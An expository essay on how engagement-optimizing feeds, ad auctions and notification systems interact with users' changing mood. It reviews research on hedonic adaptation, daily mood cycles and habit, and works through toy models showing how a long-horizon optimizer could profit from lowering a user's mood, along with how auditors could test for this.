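# Engagement Optimizers and the Time Course of User Wellbeing

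## What has to be shown, and the ideas needed to show it

An engagement optimizer is a system that chooses content, ads or messages to maximize measured use, such as minutes, clicks or return visits. Social networks, video sites and news apps often run several at once. Engagement optimizers are a type of recommender system. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes recommender systems as the algorithms that select and personalize what people see on many of the largest platforms. Most arguments about engagement optimizers' effect on wellbeing concern averages, such as whether heavy users are less happy than light ones. But a person's wellbeing also has a time course, rising and falling over hours, days and months. A system that decides what to show someone and when to interrupt them can adapt its choices to these changes or cause some of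 them.

For example, a woman who sleeps badly might watch a video app for ten minutes on an ordinary night, but still be scrolling at 1:30 a.m. when she feels low. The company trained its ranking model on minutes watched. The model receives the time, the length of her recent sessions, her scrolling speed and the clips she finished, but no data about her mood. In her history, the long sessions cluster late at night around a certain kind of clip, so the model moves those clips to the top at that hour. The notification system, which learns from the same logs, shifts her daily alert from 6 p.m. to 12:40 a.m., though nobody at the company decided on either change.

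The case is invented, and its premise that low mood goes with longer scrolling has weaker support than it might seem. Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, logged the phones of 10,099 adults for up to four weeks and collected daily mood ratings. Mood did not predict the use of social apps in the same week or the next, and day-to-day models gave similar results. *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect* reports a similar null result among 91 adolescents, from one survey prompt to the next. But Simply Psychology's *When Phones Shape Feelings, and Feelings Shape Phones* summarizes a study in which loneliness predicted slightly more phone use over the next hour, and a preprint is titled *Adolescents’ Daily Affect Predicts Their Mobile Phone Use*. The null averages do not rule the case out, because a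 personalized system needs the pattern to hold only in one person's log, and a pattern that lasts an hour can disappear in a daily average. Still, anyone who alleges the pattern has to show it for the users in question.

### How a feed, an ad auction and a notification system choose

A feed ranker starts work when the user opens the app. It gathers a pool of candidate posts, and a model predicts for each one how likely this user is to click or share, and how long she will watch. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

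score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × expected minutes

Put nearly all the weight on minutes and the result is the ranker in the case above.

In an ad auction, advertisers bid for a result, usually a click or a purchase. The platform estimates the chance that showing the ad to a given person now will produce that result, then multiplies that chance by the bid. A two-dollar bid with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents a showing, and beats a one-dollar bid with a 1.5% chance. If the second ad's chance doubles to 3% after midnight, it wins then, even though its advertiser never asked to reach tired or unhappy people. Real auctions also adjust for other factors, such as ad quality. The feed and the ads often come from separate recommenders with different objectives, as Stray and colleagues point out, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

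A notification system decides whether to interrupt a user who is away, what to send, and when. A well-designed one estimates how much more likely the user is to visit if it sends the message now than if it sends nothing, and weighs that gain against the risk that the user will turn notifications off.

Each of these systems can have a short or a long horizon. A short-horizon ranker picks whatever scores best now and ignores effects on the user's later state. A long-horizon optimizer picks actions for their total effect over many sessions, usually by reinforcement learning, a training method that credits an action with the rewards that come after it. If rₜ is the number of minutes in session t, the short-horizon ranker maximizes the expected value of rₜ alone. The long-horizon optimizer maximizes the expected value of

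rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later sessions count.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that comedy clips hold a user for 30 minutes tonight and 30 tomorrow. Bleak clips hold her for only 25 minutes tonight, but they leave her feeling low, so she scrolls for 50 tomorrow. The short-horizon ranker shows comedy because it holds her longer tonight. With γ at 0.9, comedy earns 30 + 27 = 57 over the two evenings and the bleak clips earn 25 + 45 = 70. The long-horizon optimizer therefore shows the bleak clips, giving up five minutes tonight for an evening tomorrow when she scrolls longer and feels worse. If feeling low made her delete the app instead, the same optimizer would avoid the bleak clips.

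Outsiders can't easily tell how many deployed systems have long horizons. In 2022 Stray and colleagues wrote that recommender designs struggled with long-term outcomes, even though subscription services depend on retention (whether users keep coming back over weeks or months). A company can also select for long-run effects without reinforcement learning, by running two short-horizon rankers against each other for a month and keeping the one with better retention.

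### Words for how people feel over time

Momentary affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, class life satisfaction as the cognitive part of subjective wellbeing and affect as the other part. Someone can rate her life 8 out of 10 and still feel wretched at one in the morning. What a feed shows in a given hour influences affect first, whereas the long-running surveys have mostly measured satisfaction. A mood cycle is a recurring pattern in mood, for instance over the day or the week.

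Hedonic adaptation is the return of feeling towards its usual level after a lasting change, such as a pay rise or an injury. Satiation is the decline in enjoyment of something with repetition, which recovers after a gap. Someone bored by the fortieth clip of an evening can enjoy similar clips again a few days later. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Bored?* (O’Brien, 2026) uses "hedonic adaptation" for boredom with repeated games, videos and snacks, and describes experiments suggesting that such boredom is less fixed than people expect. In one, visitors leaving a museum exhibit expected a second visit to be duller than it was for those who went round again. In another, people who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their hands, but only in the first of two rounds. If feeds work the same way, presenting content differently can delay satiation for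 a while without making the content any better.

Relapse is a return to a habit that the person had stopped or was trying to stop. In a usage log, it appears as a gap followed by a session, and so does a satisfied customer's return from holiday. An optimizer rewarded for return visits counts both as successes.

### Two classic findings and what became of them

The best-known idea about adaptation is the hedonic treadmill, which the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971. On their account, people judge each experience against a level set by past experience. New experiences shift that level, the pleasure fades, and only a constant supply of new good things could keep anyone happy. The most famous evidence for this theory came in 1978, when Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and 22 controls. The winners were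 not significantly happier than the controls, and the accident victims rated their happiness above the midpoint of the scale. Luhmann and Intelisano dispute the usual reading of this study. They note that the groups were too small to detect a weak effect, that nobody had measured happiness before the event, and that the accident victims were much less happy than the controls, by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

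Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, defined adaptation as the processes that weaken the long-term emotional impact of good and bad circumstances. The evidence they reviewed suggests that people adapt to some circumstances but not others. Prisoners mostly adjusted after a hard start, then found confinement harder to bear again as their release approached. Residents beside a new highway were as irritated after sixteen months as after four, and the share who said they would not be able to get used to the noise rose from 30 to 52 percent. Notifications look more like highway noise than like a lottery win, though none of these studies tested them.

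Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, have since shown that adaptation depends on the event. Luhmann and Intelisano report that people on average adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years, and to widowhood more slowly. The changes that follow unemployment and disability tend to last. Most of this evidence concerns life satisfaction, measured once a year, and feelings may follow a different course. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (2024) used experience sampling (asking people how they feel at several moments in daily life) and found no immediate effect of entering unemployment on affect, and generally no adaptation in the first months. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* questions the concept itself, arguing that it covers a range of processes, including judgement and coping. Someone defending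 an optimizer therefore can't assume that a harm will wear off by itself.

*Diurnal and Seasonal Mood Vary with Work, Sleep, and Daylength* (Golder and Macy, 2011) is the landmark study of daily mood cycles. Golder and Macy collected 509 million Twitter messages from about 2.4 million people, counted words for positive and negative feeling, and compared each person's messages with that person's own average. Positive words peaked early in the morning and again near midnight. Negative words were rarest in the morning and rose to a peak at night. On weekends the positive morning peak came nearly two hours later, at 9:48 instead of 7:55, which is consistent with people sleeping in. Both kinds of words were common late at night, so that time is not simply a low in mood. The method measures what people express, which Golder and Macy acknowledge may differ from what people feel.

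Later studies still find the daily cycle, but it looks modest. Mayor and Bietti (2021), in *Twitter, time and emotions*, applied three word-counting tools to about 15 million tweets. All three tools showed daily patterns, though not in every comparison, and emoji sometimes followed a different pattern. They also list earlier self-report studies that disagree about the timing, including one that found negative feeling peaked at about 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Wang, Lightman and Cristianini (2024), in *Diurnal patterns in Twitter sentiment in Italy and United Kingdom are correlated*, compared cities in the two countries during the 2020 lockdowns and found that their daily patterns matched. This is consistent with a biological clock, but shared routines could also produce it.

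*Will things feel better in the morning?* (Bu, Bone and Fancourt, 2025) shows the size of the daily cycle most clearly, using about 909,000 survey responses from 49,218 adults in England. People reported feeling best early in the day and worst around midnight. The gap was at most about 10% of a standard deviation for symptoms of depression and anxiety, and 15% for ratings such as happiness. Respondents chose when to answer, so some may have answered at midnight because they were having a bad night. A system that has only the average curve could infer very little about one user's mood at one in the morning, and would need that user's own history to infer more.

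### Three claims that people run together

Accusations against engagement optimizers tend to mix three claims:

1. The response claim: the system acts differently when the user is low.
2. The effect claim: the system's actions change how the user feels.
3. The learning claim: the system has learned to change how the user feels because this pays.

Either claim can easily be true without the other. A notification system that sends alerts at midnight, because one user opens messages at midnight when she is low, fits the response claim even if the alerts don't change her mood. A grim front page that is the same for every reader may lower everyone's mood, though its content doesn't depend on how any reader feels.

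To support the response claim, an investigator needs time-matched records of what the system did and how the user felt. The record of feeling must be measured independently of the system, which experience sampling can do. The investigator then compares the same person's low and ordinary moments. If the user gets twice as many alerts on low evenings as on ordinary ones, the claim holds in its plain form. To show that signs of the user's mood drive the difference, and not merely the hour, the investigator must compare low and ordinary moments at the same time of day. With feeds, the investigator must also separate what the system offered from what the user went looking for.

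The effect claim calls for an experiment, or something close to one, that randomly assigns people or occasions to different feeds or alerts and measures affect afterwards. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, adolescents reported better moods while using their phones, and said their mood had risen since before they picked them up. This counts against the view that phones always lower mood. But a bored teenager might have cheered up anyway, and the study concerns phone use in general, not the choices of an optimizer.

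The learning claim requires much more. The system's actions must change the user's feelings, and the changed feelings must raise later use. The training signal must extend far enough to include that rise, and the system's choices must depend on it. Without this dependence, the change in feelings is only a side effect. For example, outrage may win clicks within seconds and also leave the reader in a bad mood for the evening, and a ranker trained on clicks will keep showing it whether or not the bad mood leads to more clicks. To test for the dependence, researchers can retrain the system with no reward from later sessions, or on simulated users whose mood doesn't affect their use, and check whether it still picks the action that changes mood. In the two-evening example, the optimizer drops the bleak clips once the second evening's use no longer counts toward its reward. A system that had learned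 to cheer people up because cheerful people come back would also satisfy the claim.

None of the three claims requires that a designer intended the result. The "because" in the learning claim refers to training, which made behaviour more likely if it raised the reward. Intent matters for blame, and internal papers can be evidence of it, but the lack of an incriminating memo is weak evidence of what a trained system does.

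Ordinary context carries some of the same information as an explicit label such as "sad", so the system doesn't need the label. The leaked 2017 Facebook document about detecting teenagers' low moods drew attention to such labels. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people through 1,445 social media sessions in a week and tried to predict, before each session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. Regret was higher at night and after people had used productivity apps. Predictions from phone context alone reached an average AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and adding smartwatch data raised this only to 0.74. The sample was small and mostly students, regret is not the same as low mood, and in the group with enough watch data, predictions reached 0.70 for only 5 of 19 people when assessed individually. Some of the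 useful context, such as which app came before, is visible mainly to the phone's operating system, but the logs of any app the user opens contain the hour and her own session history.

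## Modelling how enjoyment, mood and habit change

Testing the learning claim on simulated users requires a model of how content affects a user's feelings and how those feelings affect what she does next. Psychologists and economists have built several models that cover parts of this, mostly for other purposes. Of these, the happiness equation tracks mood from one event to the next, satiation models fit an evening or a few days, and habit models fit weeks or months.

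### The happiness equation

The best-tested model of momentary affect comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people in a brain scanner choose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The equation that best explained the ratings was

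happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ dᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ dᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ dᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where t is the current trial and each Σ adds up the trials j from the first to the current one. The other symbols are:

- w₀: the person's baseline happiness.
- CRⱼ: the certain reward on trial j, if the person chose it.
- EVⱼ: the expected value (average payout) of the gamble on trial j, if the person chose that instead.
- RPEⱼ: the reward prediction error, which is the gamble's actual payout minus EVⱼ.
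- w₁, w₂ and w₃: how strongly each of these moves happiness.
- d: the decay factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly past events fade.

If someone gambles on an even chance of £2 or nothing, the expected value is £1, so a win is a surprise of +1 and a loss −1. The average decay factor was 0.61 per trial, so £1 received five trials ago has 8% of the effect of £1 received just now.

On average the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and surprises counted for more than expectations. The participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than at the start. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going.

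The same team replicated this finding in two more laboratory groups and in 18,420 people who did a short version of the experiment on their phones. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). FORRT's online atlas of replications records it as successful in the entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a term for gradual drift in mood. This version explained 64% to 69% of the variation in three non-clinical groups and 47% among patients with affective disorders.

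These percentages measure how well the equation explains the same ratings it was fitted to. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the scanner group to predict the other groups' ratings, the median fit was much lower, though still above 23%. An analyst who has no mood ratings from a user would likewise have to rely on weights fitted to other people.

The model is also harder to apply to feeds because they differ from laboratory gambling tasks. Gamblers in these tasks know the odds and the prizes, and every outcome is a sum of money or points. Feed users don't know the odds or what they might get, and a log doesn't show how much a clip was worth to them. The decay factor counts trials rather than minutes, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat a clip, a session or a day as one trial. The fit varies even between laboratory tasks. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic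 Reward*, which used a task that depended on skill, a simpler version with only past rewards explained 26% of the variation. For social feeds, the model probably needs another term as well. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that a partner's rewards also affected people's happiness, and that unequal outcomes lowered it on average, regardless of who got more.

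Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, questioned whether reward is the right input. They had 75 people choose repeatedly between two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won, but people had to learn each car's chance of winning from the results. In a stable version of the task, the same car won 80% of the races throughout. In a volatile version, the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

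Blain and Rutledge then compared how well two kinds of surprise explained happiness. Surprise about winning was the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the chance of winning that the person had learned to expect. It explained 50% of the variation in happiness in the stable task and 44% in the volatile one, while surprise about the number of points explained 38% and 39%. Adding the expected chance of winning to the better model raised its fit to 58% and 62%.

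The paper's title is broader than its result. Blain and Rutledge expect reward size to affect happiness in a task where people had to learn about it. A simpler model that counted only recent wins and losses fitted about as well. The study is still a reason not to treat "quality" as the only thing that can surprise a user. Someone who opens a feed to find out whether a friend has had her baby may care mainly about whether the news is there, however good the other posts are.

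The weights also differ between people, which matters most for users whose mood is already low. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, studied 74 people in the laboratory and 1,833 on phones. People with worse depressive symptoms had a lower baseline mood, but they did not react less to surprises. Depression and anxiety usually occur together, so Wang and colleagues separated the traits specific to each. The depression traits went with weaker reactions to surprises and the anxiety traits with stronger ones, so the two may have cancelled out in earlier studies. But the correlations were weak, and for anxiety only one of the three non-clinical groups had a significant correlation on its own. It would be sensible to simulate users with low mood with both weak and strong reactions to surprises.

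Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, fitted the same kind of equation in two studies, with 179 and 288 people. Baseline mood was correlated with current depressive symptoms but did not predict how they changed over the next three weeks.

### What alternating quality does to mood

This example isolates the effect of surprises by keeping only the prediction-error term, with a weight of 1. A feed's quality has been 5 out of 10 for so long that the user expects 5, and then it rises to 7. At each step, her expectation moves halfway to the new quality. The decay factor is 0.6, so the effect on her mood is the new surprise plus 0.6 times the previous effect.

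| Step | Quality | Expectation | Surprise | Effect on mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.75 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.875 | 0.125 | 0.93 |

The effect peaks at the second step and then fades, summing to 10. When quality falls back to 5, the surprises are −2, −1, −0.5 and so on, and the effect sums to −10. Alternating quality therefore makes mood swing without a net gain.

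A cleverer schedule wouldn't change this. Her expectation moves by half of each surprise, so the surprises must add up to twice the total change in her expectation, which here is 2 × 2 = 4. Each surprise then affects mood by 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 times its size, and 4 × 2.5 = 10. In general,

total effect on mood = change in expectation ÷ [a(1 − d)]

where a is the share of the gap that expectations close at each step. The order and number of changes don't appear in the formula. Any mixture of good and bad content that ends with her expecting what she expected at the start adds up to zero.

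In the full equation, though, lasting improvements do keep mood higher, because the weight on expectations, w₂, was positive. If that carries over to feeds, a user who has come to expect 7 instead of 5 has a mood that is higher by 2 × 2.5 × w₂ = 5w₂ at every later step. An analyst who leaves out this term assumes complete adaptation and will conclude that permanently improving a feed is pointless.

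Drops might also hurt more than rises help. In Blain and Rutledge's tasks, losses moved happiness more than wins did. If bad surprises counted one and a half times as much as good ones, each cycle of the alternating feed would leave the user worse off by 5. But the experiment doesn't establish this asymmetry, because prediction errors with equal weights could produce the same pattern. People won 81% of their races in the stable task, so a loss was a bigger surprise than a win. In the volatile task they won only 63%, and the difference between the effects of losses and wins was smaller.

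### Mood as a running estimate of whether things are improving

In the happiness equation, surprises affect mood, but mood doesn't affect anything. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood's function is to help update expectations. In this theory, mood is a running estimate of whether things are getting better or worse. An animal that finds more fruit than it expected on several trees in a row should expect more from the other trees, because sun or rain has probably helped them all. A good mood speeds up this adjustment by making each new piece of fruit seem better than it is. Once expectations have caught up, the surprises stop and mood returns to normal.

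Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, had already put this feedback into a formula:

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

Here r is the actual reward, m is mood on a scale from −1 to 1, and f is the strength of the bias. If f is 1, mood makes no difference. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like about 11 in a fairly good mood (m = 0.5) and about 9.1 in a fairly bad one (m = −0.5). A surprise is the difference between the perceived reward and the expected one, and mood is a running average of recent surprises. For a feed, this would mean that a clip's watch time depends partly on the clips before it.

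Eldar and Niv tested the idea on 56 people, who played slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw in which they won or lost $7. The draw changed their mood during the next game, but the difference was no longer significant by the game after that. Later they chose between machines that paid out equally often, some from before the draw and some from after it. Among participants who had scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood, winners preferred the machines from after the draw and losers preferred the earlier ones. The other participants showed no such bias, so an analyst shouldn't give every simulated user this feedback.

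With strong enough feedback, mood in the model never settles. Eldar and Niv show that after any initial surprise it keeps oscillating, even if the reward stays constant, when

f > exp[(1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ)/r]

where exp is the exponential function, ηᵥ is the speed at which expectations update, and ηₕ is the speed at which mood does. With a reward of 10 and equal speeds, the threshold is about 1.22. This result comes from mathematics and simulation. Real mood cycles typically take months, and the experiment involved one draw. But if some users do work this way, their moods could cycle while the feed stays the same, so a mood cycle in a user's record isn't enough to show that a system is driving it.

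Eldar and colleagues also describe a route to low mood that needs no feedback. Someone who learns more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones will keep expecting too much, and so keep being disappointed. Suppose the user of the alternating feed closes half the gap when quality rises, but only a quarter of it when quality falls. A rise still adds 10, but a fall now subtracts 20, so each cycle leaves her 10 worse off. If the two rates are swapped, so that she learns faster from bad surprises, each cycle leaves her 10 better off. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this second pattern may be the usual one, because most people are in a good mood and avoid risks. Whether alternating quality harms a user could therefore depend on two learning rates that nobody has measured in feeds.

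### Satiation, recovery and interruptions

Expectations are not the only reason enjoyment fades. A user can know exactly how good a comedian is and still have had enough. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this as a "bandit" problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoff. For each item,

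s(t+1) = k × [s(t) + u(t)] + noise

enjoyment(t) = b − λ s(t)

where s is the user's satiation with the item, and u is 1 if the system shows it at that step and 0 if not. The retention factor k, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The base reward b is how enjoyable the item is when fresh, and λ sets how much satiation reduces that enjoyment.

One simulated item in the paper has b = 10, λ = 2 and k = 0.8. Ignoring noise, if the system shows it repeatedly, its value falls from 10 to 8.4, 7.1, 6.1 and so on towards 2. If the system then skips it for three steps once its value is near 2, the value recovers to 5.9.

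Leqi and colleagues prove that a short-horizon ranker, which always picks the item the user would enjoy most right now, is optimal when satiation follows the formula without noise and all items have the same b, k and λ. The ranker then rotates through all the items. When items differ, resting a favourite can be better. Suppose A is worth 4.75 when fresh and B is worth 4, with k = 0.5 and λ = 1. Picking the best item at each of three steps gives A, A, A, for a total of 4.75 + 4.25 + 4 = 13. The order A, B, A gives 4.75 + 4 + 4.5 = 13.25.

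Leqi and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. To learn how fast a user tires of an item, the method shows it many times in a row, which most products could hardly do with real users. It also treats each item separately, so it assumes that a diner who tires of one pizzeria will enjoy another as much as before. In a feed, the model would make more sense for types of clip than for single clips. The formula also describes enjoyment, but logs record use, and someone can keep scrolling well after they stop enjoying the clips.

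Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, model changes in taste instead. They represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers, p, and each item as a matching list, v. The closer the match, the higher the user's rating. Their rule for hedonic adaptation is

p(t+1) = p(t) + a[p̄ − p(t)]

where p̄ is the user's baseline taste and a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of return. If a is 0.1, half of any change in taste disappears within about seven steps, whatever the system shows. Their rule for mere exposure, the tendency to like familiar things more, replaces p̄ with v(t), the item the system has just shown, so tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends.

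Another rule from Curmei and colleagues moves a user's tastes towards items that turn out better than the user's recent average and away from items that turn out worse. In simulations, this made interest build up, collapse and build up again, a pattern they did not find in the psychological literature. The paper's printed formula subtracts the current rating from the past average, which contradicts its description of the rule, so a correct implementation reverses the subtraction.

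Curmei and colleagues ran simulations but did not test their rules on data from real users. In the experiments they cite, liking sometimes fell with exposure and sometimes rose. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. In another, each extra exposure to a product's design raised its rating by about 0.2 points out of 7. An analyst therefore needs data on the content in question before assuming that repetition raises or lowers liking.

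Breaks have a similarly mixed effect. In *Interrupted Consumption*, Nelson and Meyvis (2008) report six studies of experiences such as listening to songs or noises and sitting in a massage chair, with or without a break. Interruptions made pleasant experiences more enjoyable and unpleasant ones more irritating. They suggest that people adapt to both kinds of experience and that a break partly undoes the adaptation. Yet people avoided breaks in pleasant experiences and chose them in unpleasant ones.

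The formula from *Rebounding Bandits* can't reproduce the unpleasant half of this finding. It subtracts satiation from enjoyment, so a nasty noise would get worse with repetition and a break would make it more bearable. A simple repair is to multiply instead:

enjoyment(t) = b × [1 − λ s(t)]

with λ small enough that the bracket stays positive. Now a noise that starts at −10 might fade to −6 as the listener gets used to it, and a break might bring it back to −9. For content that people never get used to, λ would be zero and breaks would make no difference.

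If the finding carries over to feeds, spacing out music or comedy should make each piece more enjoyable. Spreading distressing news across a dozen alerts in a day could make each alert feel nearly as bad as the first. Grouping the alerts may therefore be better, though showing less distressing news would be better still. Because people misjudged what breaks would do, their willingness to continue is a poor guide to whether a pause would help. The system's objective should determine when to schedule breaks, and it has to count the time after a session as well as the enjoyment during it.

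### Habit stocks and cues

Satiation makes people want less of something after they have had a lot of it. Habit does the opposite, over a longer period. The standard economic model is Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), in which past use builds up a stock. In a simple version,

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + c(t)

where S is the habit stock, c is current use, and δ is the share of the stock that wears off at each step. A person's wellbeing depends on both c and S. Use is habit-forming if a larger stock makes further use more attractive, and harmful if a larger stock also lowers wellbeing.

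Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evening is worth 6 to a new user with an hour of scrolling and 5 without it. After a year of heavy use, it is worth 4 with scrolling and 1 without. Her wellbeing has fallen whether or not she scrolls, but scrolling now adds 3 instead of 1, so she scrolls more reliably and her minutes of use rise.

Becker and Murphy's user foresees all this and takes it into account when she starts. Laibson's *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001) keeps the foresight but gives each cue its own stock. A cue is anything that regularly accompanies use, such as getting into bed. Its stock rises if she uses the app when the cue is present, falls if she doesn't, and stays the same when the cue is absent. The two models therefore differ on the risk of relapse after a month away from the app. The habit weakens wherever she spends the month in Becker and Murphy's model, but in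 Laibson's the craving is intact on her first night home if she never met the usual cue while away.

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) goes further by allowing cues to cause mistakes. A person is normally in a "cold" state, in which she weighs her options. A cue can put her into a "hot" state, in which she uses whether or not it is worth it to her. Past use makes this more likely, and avoiding cues makes it less likely. If each alert had a 2% chance of triggering the hot state, independently of the others, 35 alerts in a week would give a 51% chance of at least one lapse. She may know this and turn the alerts off while she is in the cold state.

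These three papers are theoretical and draw mainly on evidence about drugs, alcohol and tobacco. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the rational version on cigarette sales in US states. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise cut smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, which is the pattern expected if the habit stock shrinks slowly. For phones, the most direct test is *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), a randomized experiment that paid people to use social media less for a limited period. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

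That experiment supports a habit stock for social media, but it does not support hot states or separate stocks for separate cues. The choice between these models matters because it changes how the same log should be interpreted. If a user opens an app at midnight after three weeks away, Becker and Murphy's model implies that she judged it worthwhile, all things considered. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, she may have opened it against her own judgement because an alert arrived.

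## Working out what an engagement optimizer gains from a user's mood

To find out what a system would gain by changing a user's feelings, an analyst needs a model of how content changes them and an amount of use for each mood. The analyst can then compare the system's possible policies, which are rules for which content to show in each state. Two moods and two kinds of content are enough to distinguish the short-horizon ranker from the long-horizon optimizer, and to test whether a user's freedom to quit protects her.

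### An example with two moods

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each day the user is in a good mood or a low one. The system shows her either absorbing content, which is hard to put down, or restorative content, which tends to leave her feeling better.

| Mood today | Content | Minutes today | Chance that her mood changes by tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Absorbing | 25 | 0.4 |
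| Good | Restorative | 30 | 0.1 |
| Low | Absorbing | 60 | 0.2 |
| Low | Restorative | 40 | 0.7 |

The short-horizon ranker looks only at today's minutes, so it shows restorative content when she feels good and absorbing content when she feels low.

How often she is low in the long run depends on two chances: p, that a good day leads to a low one, and r, that a low day leads to a good one. If s is the share of days on which she is low, moves into low mood must eventually balance moves out of it:

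(1 − s) × p = s × r, so s = p ÷ (p + r)

Under the short-horizon ranker, p is 0.1 and r is 0.2, so she is low on a third of days and averages ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 60 = 40 minutes. The same calculation for all four possible policies gives:

| Policy | Share of days low | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Always absorbing | 2/3 | 48.3 |
| Restorative when good, absorbing when low | 1/3 | 40 |
| Always restorative | 1/8 | 31.25 |
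| Absorbing when good, restorative when low | 4/11 | 30.5 |

The long-horizon optimizer always shows absorbing content. This loses 5 minutes of her time on each good day but leads to more low days, when she scrolls for an hour.

An engagement optimizer does not need to look far ahead to choose content that lowers a user's mood. Let D be the extra future use it can expect from her if she is low rather than in a good mood. Showing her absorbing content on a good day reduces that day's use by 5 minutes and raises her chance of being low tomorrow by 0.3, so the optimizer gains if 0.3γD is more than 5. Under the short-horizon ranker's policy, D = 30 + 0.7γD, where 30 is today's difference in minutes and 0.7 is the increase in her chance of being low tomorrow if she is low today. Solving for D shows that the optimizer gains when γ > 0.4. An optimizer that values tomorrow's minutes at half of today's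 (γ = 0.5) will therefore pick the content that lowers her mood.

The long-horizon optimizer is worse than the short-horizon ranker and harder to detect. The short-horizon ranker treats her differently when her mood is low, so the response claim is true of it, but it never sacrifices minutes to lower her mood, so the learning claim is false. The long-horizon optimizer has learned to lower her mood because doing so gains more minutes overall, so the learning claim is true of it. But it shows her the same kind of content every day, so the response claim is false, and an audit that only compares low days with ordinary days would find no problem.

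A short-horizon ranker can also end up with the always-absorbing policy by accident, without planning ahead. This can happen if it can't sense her mood and only compares the average minutes she spends on each kind of content. The outcome then depends on which kind it shows first. When she is low on a share s of days, absorbing content averages 25 + 35s minutes and restorative content averages 30 + 10s, so absorbing content averages more once s is above 0.2. A ranker that starts with restorative content keeps s at 1/8, where restorative content averages more, so it doesn't switch. One that starts with absorbing content raises s to 2/3, where absorbing content averages more, so it doesn't switch either.

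### Whether the risk of quitting protects her

A common defence of long horizons is that unhappy users leave, so a company that wants to keep its users has to treat them well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) express this optimistic view in the subtitle of *Focus on the Long-Term*, which presents a long-term focus as good for both users and business. Their starting point was that the effect a company measures during an experiment does not always predict the effect after users have adapted.

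The example can test this defence. Suppose that each day the user quits for good with a small probability b, and that on low days the probability is b + c. Her total use before she quits is then roughly

total minutes = average minutes a day ÷ (b + c × s)

The always-absorbing policy and the short-horizon one tie when 48.3 ÷ (b + ⅔c) = 40 ÷ (b + ⅓c), which gives c ≈ 0.79b. The short-horizon policy and the always-restorative one tie at c ≈ 1.6b. With b at 0.1% a day, the totals are:

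| Extra daily chance of quitting when low (c) | Always absorbing | Short-horizon ranker | Always restorative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 36,250 | 34,286 | 29,412 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 30,000 | 27,778 |
| 0.2% | 20,714 | 24,000 | 25,000 |

In the top row, the always-absorbing policy earns the most even though she leaves after about 750 days instead of 941, because the company gets more of her time each day until then. Restorative content earns more only if she is at least 2.6 times as likely to quit on a low day as on a good one.

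These thresholds favour the defence because they count minutes years from now as much as minutes today. Discounting works like an extra chance of quitting that doesn't depend on mood, so b in the thresholds becomes roughly b + (1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 a day and b is still 0.1%, the always-absorbing policy stays ahead until c is almost nine times b.

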